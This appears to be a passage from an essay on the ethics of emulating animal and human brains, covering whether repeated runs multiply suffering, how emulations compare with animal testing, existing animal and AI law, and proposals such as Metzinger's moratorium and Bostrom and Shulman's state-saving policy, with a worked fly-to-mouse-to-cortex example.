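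The total also depends on whether identical runs add up. Bostrom argues that they do. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, is less sure. Kent imagines Alice, whose brain can be scanned before she dies at 21. Her emulation can live a good life in an isolated virtual world. A programmer could run that same life many times, or use the same resources to give many different people one life each. Kent distinguishes two intuitions against repeating Alice's life: "replication futility", that another run adds nothing, and "replication inferiority", that it adds something, but less than a new life would.

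The results for the mouse are very different. The middle row uses an illustrative assumption that each run counts for 0.1% less than the one before.

| Assumption | Total if sentient | Expected total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every run counts fully | 10,000 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Each run counts slightly less than the last | About 1,000 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Only the first run counts | 1 minute | 0.6 seconds |

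Kent argues that if a perfect repeat of a life adds nothing, a repeat in which one patch of colour looks slightly different can add hardly anything. So under replication futility, 10,000 runs with trivial variations would still count as little more than one. Runs that test different drugs at different doses could add more, because the experiences might differ. Kent can find no good reason to think it matters whether the team uses one computer 10,000 times or 10,000 computers at once.

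Kent's intuitions are more convincing for good lives than for pain. A universe with a billion identical Alices does seem less worth creating than one with a billion different people, but that may be because variety is valuable in itself. Lack of variety doesn't seem to be what makes torture bad. Kent would feel only muted gratitude for a promise to repeat a pleasant year exactly, but a person told that they would relive the same agonising minute 10,000 times, forgetting it each time, would surely not be so indifferent to the last 9,999. A team that is unsure could give a 50% chance to "every run counts" and 50% to "only the first counts". The expected total would then be about 50 minutes, so even a serious doubt about duplication only halves the figure.

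### The cost of too much caution

Sandberg is cautious but doesn't oppose the research. He thinks emulations could replace many animal experiments, and the animals used in those experiments are almost certainly sentient.

Suppose the team would otherwise use 50 living mice, each in pain for an hour. That is 50 hours of pain, compared with an expected 1.7 hours for the emulation. If the team abandons the emulation out of concern for its welfare and goes back to the mice, it will make things much worse. People with epilepsy would also be harmed if a useful drug arrived later. Chomanski adds that a complete ban would give up the benefits and might leave the work to unscrupulous people on a black market.

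This is a strong argument for using a doubtful emulation in place of living animals. It is weaker in three situations. One is when researchers use the emulation for experiments that nobody would have done on animals. This may happen because living mice are expensive and laws limit their use, while another run of a finished emulation is cheap. In the example, the expected pain reaches 50 hours after 300,000 runs.

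The argument also weakens as emulations improve. A crude model probably feels nothing, but it is a poor substitute for a mouse. An excellent model is a good substitute partly because it reproduces what happens in a mouse's brain, which is also why a functionalist would think it might suffer. At a 50% chance of sentience, only 6,000 one-minute runs would match the expected suffering of the 50 mice. Whether the emulation was kinder than using animals would then depend mostly on virtual painkillers.

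Finally, researchers would need many animals to build the emulation. Sloat reports in *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* that Sandberg expects the first attempts to use animals such as pond snails and fruit flies, followed by vertebrates such as mice. Those animals suffer whether or not the project succeeds. A working emulation that laboratories share widely could easily replace more animals than were used to build it, but a project that stalls halfway will replace none.

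### When nobody meant to do it

If a mouse emulation suffers for a week, its suffering is just as bad whether or not anyone knew about it. The team can be less to blame if it caused the suffering by accident, but how much less depends on what the team knew, what it could easily have found out, and what it did about the risk.

Bostrom imagines two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas. One hears what might be knocking from inside but can't be certain that it wasn't the wind. The other says that since they aren't certain, they should stop wasting time and start. Their uncertainty is no excuse, because checking is easy and a mistake could kill someone. A laboratory behaves in much the same way if it sees its emulation guarding an injured paw and carries on because nobody has proved that software can feel.

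A team whose silent, disconnected network unexpectedly turned out to be sentient would be much less blameworthy. Teams that never considered the question fall between these cases. Ignorance would have been a good excuse when brain models were tiny, but it is a worse one for anyone who tries to copy a mammal's brain as accurately as possible, since they know the original has a mind.

Once a team has good reason to think it has made a mind, it matters little that it did so by accident. Parents have duties to a child they didn't plan, and Bostrom holds that whoever brings a being into existence must make fair provision for it. Bostrom and Shulman place this obligation on both the original developer and whoever causes a particular copy to exist. A student who downloads another laboratory's emulation and runs it would therefore have duties too.

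The first duty is to end any suffering, and the safest way is usually to pause the emulation and save its state. A pause stops pain at once and can be reversed if the alarm was false. Deleting the emulation would also stop the pain, but it would destroy any chance of giving the mind a better life and much of the evidence about what had happened to it. After the pause, the team should check whether other copies are running, including those inside automated searches.

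Restarting needs more care, because an emulation saved during a seizure will still be having it when it restarts. The team could restore an earlier state or repair the cause first. If the emulation is of a person, someone should wake it in comfortable surroundings, explain what has happened and ask what it wants. If it is of a mouse, the team has to judge from its behaviour and activity whether it can have a tolerable life. If it can't, and nobody can see how to repair it, leaving it off is probably kindest.

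## What should laboratories do while the threshold is unknown?

In Europe, a laboratory that wants to emulate a mouse needs permission to put electrodes in the living animal, but animal research law does not require permission to run the emulation. Any precautions for the emulation are up to the laboratory and its funders.

### Rules for animals, tissue and AI

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) protects live vertebrates and live cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. British law has much the same scope. In the United States, the federal policy on publicly funded health research applies only to live vertebrates. These rules don't cover software, which is neither alive nor a vertebrate in the legal sense. They don't cover living fruit flies either, so a laboratory that followed Sandberg's rule of treating an emulation like the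 original animal would have no legal standard to copy for a fly.

Lawmakers have sometimes extended protection without waiting for proof. According to Understanding Animal Research's *Octopus*, Britain protected the common octopus in 1993 after considering evidence about its nervous system and potential capacity for pain, and extended protection to all other cephalopods in 2013. The European directive also covers mammal foetuses in the last third of development because they are at greater risk of pain and distress, according to the European Parliament. These are useful precedents for emulations, but British ministers can extend the law by order only to other invertebrates, so protecting software would probably take a new act.

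The directive's rule on anaesthesia would also be worth copying. An experiment still needs approval even if the researchers successfully anaesthetise the animal. Under a similar rule, a laboratory could not avoid review by giving its emulated mice virtual painkillers, which might not work.

Oversight of brain organoids is also light. Researchers generally need consent from the person whose cells they use, and the rules for animal research apply if they transplant an organoid into an animal. The International Society for Stem Cell Research's 2021 guidelines do not require specialised review for brain organoids that stay in a dish, on the grounds that there is no evidence that they are conscious or feel pain. The guidelines ask researchers to watch for problems as organoids become more complex, but they don't specify a size or type of activity at which review should begin.

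Some American legislators want to settle in advance whether AI is sentient. Idaho and Utah have barred AI from legal personhood, but this leaves sentience open, since a mouse is sentient without being a legal person. Bills introduced in Ohio and Missouri in 2025 would go further and declare AI systems non-sentient. The Ohio bill defines AI as software, machines or systems that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, such as learning or problem solving, and produce outputs by computational methods.

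That wording would almost certainly cover an emulated human, however accurate. It would probably cover an emulated mouse that learned its way through a maze, but perhaps not a fly model that can't learn because its synapses are frozen. The bill's declaration of non-sentience would therefore apply most clearly to the best candidates for sentience. A legislature can decide whether an emulation has legal rights, but not whether it can suffer. Such a law wouldn't prevent a laboratory from taking its own precautions, though it might make them harder for a regulator to require.

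### What the Human Brain Project left unanswered

The Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, was the institution most likely to set rules for simulated brains, because its goals included simulating the human brain and it spent about 4.5% of its budget on ethics and society.

Salles, Bjaalie and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Brain Project*, ask how complex a machine must be before people should err on the side of assuming it has some moral status, and how much status they should assume. They don't propose an answer to either question. They also suggest that islands of consciousness in damaged brains might mean that a partial or simplified model could be sentient.

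The project's formal recommendations were about other things. *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (Bitsch, 2023) lists three official Opinions, on data protection, military and security uses of neuroscience, and trust in AI. *Brain Models and Digital Twins* (Salles, 2022) names five practical issues raised by brain models in medicine: data protection, justice, human relations, dual use and consent. These all concern the people who use the models or supply the data. At a conference reported by The McGill Daily, someone asked Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who first led the project, whether he would be allowed to turn off a simulated brain that became conscious. He replied that the rights of a future simulation were "a topic in the ethics part" of the project.

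These priorities were reasonable in 2014. The Ethics Blog predicted that year that the project would simulate only limited brain functions, often in mice, while its data came from real patients whose privacy was already at risk. But later laboratories with better models had no established threshold for taking precautions.

They did inherit some useful lessons about organisation. In the anthology that Bitsch edited, three members of the project's ethics advisory board concluded that the usual topics of neuroethics mattered less than problems caused by the project's size, such as unclear responsibility, exaggerated expectations and the temptation to treat the project as too big to fail. They recommended identifying high-risk areas, making particular people responsible, and publishing information unless there was an important reason not to. An emulation project with separate teams for scanning,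 modelling and virtual bodies could easily have the same problems. The modellers might add pain circuits in the same month that another team connects the body, with nobody responsible for considering the two together.

The project's ethics team rejected a "laundry list" of issues early on because the list might be endless. Bernd Stahl, the project's ethics director, came to regret that decision and later argued for a list, since ethical issues change fairly slowly and past projects are a good guide to the next. A list for emulation could start with features that make a mind more likely or its suffering worse.

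Zanichelli and colleagues include no such list in the field's most detailed recent plan. They leave out both ethics and consciousness, which is fair in a technical survey. But they also recommend that startups and specialised research organisations do more of the work, and these may lack the ethics committees that universities have.

### Four proposals

Metzinger proposes a global moratorium in *Artificial Suffering* (2021). Jonathan Birch argues in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that regulation should address risks beyond those of present technology. Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas set out voluntary commitments for research organisations in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*. Bostrom and Shulman suggest smaller steps that AI developers could take now.

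| Proposal | What triggers it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Metzinger | Research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it | Stopping until 2050, unless better evidence justifies changing the ban |
| Birch | A credible path from present work to a sentient system | Stricter rules than present risks alone would justify, including licences and a code of practice |
| Butlin and Lappas | Research that might produce a conscious system, intentionally or not | Gradual steps, protection against suffering, outside advice, and care about what to publish and claim |
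| Bostrom and Shulman | Running one of the most advanced AI systems | Saving its final state, and making someone at the largest organisations responsible for digital minds' interests |

Metzinger argues that nobody can calculate the risk of creating suffering on a vast scale, because nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals. He thinks it is unethical to take a risk that is both incalculable and potentially irreversible. He wants researchers to study artificial suffering during the ban, and would shorten, extend or replace it depending on what they find. He admits that this research might produce the first artificial suffering.

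He also gives four conditions he considers necessary for suffering. The system must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. Some states in that model must be negative, meaning the system wants them to end. Finally, the system must be unable to experience those states as mere representations, because otherwise it could distance itself from them. If engineers can reliably block any one of these conditions, they prevent suffering.

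A cautious laboratory could use these conditions by trying to show that its model has no representation of itself. But the conditions come from Metzinger's own theory of the self. Meeting them would not reassure anyone who thinks a very simple creature can be in pain without a sense of self.

The moratorium is weak against minds created by accident because it applies only to teams that "knowingly" risk creating one. It would restrict careful teams but exempt a team that has never considered whether its model could be conscious. It would work better if it also covered risks that a competent team should have recognised. Birch's licensing proposal avoids this problem because it covers companies whose work creates even a small risk of sentience, whatever their aims.

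*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) raises a different objection. It calls the moratorium unsound as currently formulated and says that the argument for it rests on a category error. The error would have to be very clear to defeat the moratorium, because Metzinger doesn't claim to know that machines will ever be conscious and his case requires only a serious possibility that they will be.

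Birch argues for running ahead because technology can change faster than regulation. This could easily happen in emulation. If researchers discovered how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, they could turn an inaccurate mouse model into a good one within months, while a new law might take years. Deciding which paths are credible is difficult. A company's promise to emulate a mouse by a certain date is a poor basis for regulation, because companies have reasons to be optimistic. Technical milestones would be better, such as the first model that correctly predicts how a whole fish brain responds to interference.

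Butlin and Lappas's principles are the easiest to build into a research plan. They recommend that an organisation approach conscious systems in phases and consult outside experts about whether and how to continue. They also recommend that researchers share information, except where it would help irresponsible people create conscious systems and mistreat them. That exception is unusually important for emulations, because the file containing a mouse emulation may be the mouse's mind, ready to run, while a paper about it only describes a method. A laboratory could let outside reviewers test the model on the laboratory's computers without giving them a copy.

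The principles also rule out overconfident statements. Andregg's remark that Eon's virtual fly was "conscious in a limited sense" is hard to reconcile with that, as would be a confident claim that no software can ever feel anything. The main weakness is that the commitments are voluntary, so the organisations that most need them can ignore them.

### Saving a system without running it again

Bostrom and Shulman suggest ideally saving a system's complete state whenever a run ends. If that costs too much, they would keep what is needed to reconstruct the state exactly, such as the original model, every input and the random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). Failing that, they would keep enough to make a close copy. They suggest spending about 0.1% of the cost of running a system on storage. For a human emulation, which the 2026 memo estimates would cost $20,000 to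 $80,000 an hour to run, that would be $20 to $80 an hour.

If a laboratory saves an emulation's seeds instead of its states, it has to run the experiment again to reconstruct the final state. If the experiment was painful, and Bostrom is right that identical runs each contain their own experience, rerunning it to rescue the mind that suffered would repeat the pain. A laboratory should therefore save the end state of any run that might have been painful, and use seeds only for other runs. Exact reconstruction may also fail on a large computer, because processors that add numbers in a different order can get slightly different results, and those differences grow in a chaotic network.

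### Medicine, enforcement and needless protection

The usual objection to precautions, that they would slow down medicine, is a serious one against a moratorium until 2050 but not against keeping better records. Salles describes how doctors hope to use personalised brain models to predict how a patient's disease will develop. A model that treats each brain region as a single average is a weak candidate for consciousness, so Metzinger could exempt it from the moratorium. He would find it harder to exempt an accurate mouse emulation, even though banning it could send researchers back to living mice.

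This is awkward for Metzinger, who thinks preventing suffering is more important than increasing happiness. He could reply that laboratories use a limited number of mice, while people could copy a suffering program with no obvious limit. That reply is convincing for software that anyone can download, but less so for one emulation that a laboratory tightly controls.

Rules would also be hard to enforce. A single graphics chip can run a model with as many neurons as an insect, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so no inspector could find every emulated fly. A human emulation would need thousands of advanced chips, which would be much harder to hide. Regulators could also intervene before any emulation exists, because mapping a mammal's brain takes dozens of electron microscopes, which very few organisations could afford. Funders could make an ethics plan a condition of paying for the scan,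 but it would be too late for this once the finished emulation was on the internet.

A global ban would also need governments to cooperate, and Metzinger has little faith in them. He served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020 and says the group removed artificial suffering from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists saw long-term risks as a threat to their marketing. He concludes that researchers bear most of the responsibility. That may be true, but it supports professional standards more than a ban that only governments could enforce.

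Bostrom and Shulman thought in 2023 that calls for government regulation were premature, and warned that conscientious organisations should not burden themselves so heavily that they fall behind. They suggested that inspectors could eventually be digital minds that examine a private computer, report any crimes and forget everything else they saw. This would protect trade secrets, but someone would also have to look after the inspectors' welfare.

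Laboratories will almost certainly end up protecting software that feels nothing, but storing a file needlessly wastes only a little money. A small chance of sentience is therefore enough to justify keeping records and storing files, though a laboratory should want stronger evidence before it gives up an experiment that could help patients.

### From fly to mouse to human tissue

Suppose a laboratory plans to emulate a fly, then a mouse, then a piece of human cortex, to study epilepsy. Birch's principle would apply from the first day, even if the fly model is harmless, because the plan later includes a mammal. The other proposals depend more on each model's features. None of the proposals is a checklist for brain models, so the table applies their reasoning to features they don't always mention.

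| Feature | Metzinger | Butlin and Lappas | Bostrom and Shulman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Not a trigger by itself | A new phase if it makes consciousness more likely | Matters, because storage starts with the most advanced systems |
| Plasticity | A trigger if it lets the model learn to represent itself | A new phase, since experience could become richer | Changes how much there is to save |
| Virtual body | The main trigger, if the model represents the body as its own | A new phase | Not a trigger by itself |
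| Pain circuits | A trigger in a model that has a self | A new phase, with protection against suffering | A reason to design the experiment so that little of the run is unpleasant |
| Run length | Even one bad moment counts | Short runs first | Save the state when each run ends, however short |

The laboratory starts with a model of the fly brain like Shiu's. Metzinger's moratorium would probably not apply, because nothing in the model seems to represent a self. It might apply if the team added a virtual body and plasticity, and the model began to track where its body was and what was happening to it. Neurons that detect damage would then be a further reason for concern. Butlin and Lappas's principles would have the team consult outside experts before combining these features, and again before moving on to mice.

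Laboratories can develop good habits while they are still emulating flies, because saving the state of a fly brain model takes little storage. Each of the 127,400 neurons in Shiu's model has two changing quantities. At eight bytes per quantity, the state of the whole brain takes up about two megabytes, plus a little for spikes in transit. The team could save the final state of every run. It should also keep the wiring, parameters, software version and inputs, and log how many runs took place and how long they lasted, including runs inside automated searches. It should record which behaviours it tuned the model to produce.

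A mouse emulation needs several reviews because the laboratory will probably add its parts one at a time. A cortex with frozen synapses and no body is a fairly weak candidate for suffering on Metzinger's view. The brainstem and hypothalamus add relatively few neurons, but including them would matter a great deal to anyone persuaded by Merker. If the model developed even a rudimentary sense of self once connected to a virtual body, the project would cross what Metzinger calls a red line, and he would have it stop. Under Birch's approach, the laboratory could continue if it had a licence and could justify the experiment.

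Under the phased approach, the team would add the body, pain circuits and plasticity separately, so that if the emulation behaves strangely, they have a better idea why. The team could begin with runs of a few seconds and ask for a new review before running the model for hours, or before starting a search whose runs add up to hours. They should also decide in advance what would make them pause, such as the emulation guarding an injured paw without being tuned to do so. Someone outside the team should have the power to order a pause, because people who have spent years building a model are not the best judges of whether to switch it off.

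Storage is still manageable if the synapses are frozen. With two quantities for each of 70 million neurons, one state takes up about 1.1 gigabytes, and 10,000 runs take up 11 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. If the synapses change during a run, their final values must be saved too. The cortex simulated on Fugaku has 26 billion synapses. At four bytes each, that is about 104 gigabytes per run, or roughly 1,000 terabytes for 10,000 runs. If the laboratory can't store everything, it should prioritize long runs, runs with active pain circuits and runs that ended in an unexpected state. It should also keep the starting states of these runs, so that someone could later restore the emulation as it was before any harm.

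At the last stage, the laboratory emulates a cubic centimetre of cortex that a surgeon removed from a patient with epilepsy. If it has the same density of neurons as the cubic millimetre that researchers have already mapped, it contains about 16 million, fewer than a quarter as many as a whole mouse brain. A rule based on size would therefore require less caution than for the mouse. That might be correct, since a fragment of cortex without a brainstem or body is unlikely to suffer and very unlikely to be sapient. The laboratory should ask for another review if it connects the fragment to an emulated brainstem, gives it a body, or supplies artificial input that keeps it in a wake-like state for long periods.

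The team also grows organoids from the same patient's cells, to compare them with the emulation. Metzinger's moratorium covers "post-biotic" systems, so it might stop work on the software but not on the living tissue. Birch separately proposes treating an organoid as a candidate for sentience if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and keeps track of the organoid's needs. Bostrom and Shulman's storage policy can't help an organoid, because nobody can save the complete state of living tissue and restart it later.

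The patient's consent should explicitly cover emulation and state how many copies the laboratory may run, for how long, and who else may have them. It should also say what happens if the patient later withdraws. Data protection rules might require the laboratory to delete the files, while concern for a possible mind would be a reason to keep them. Keeping a sealed copy that nobody may run could be a reasonable compromise, but the patient has to agree to it before the scan.
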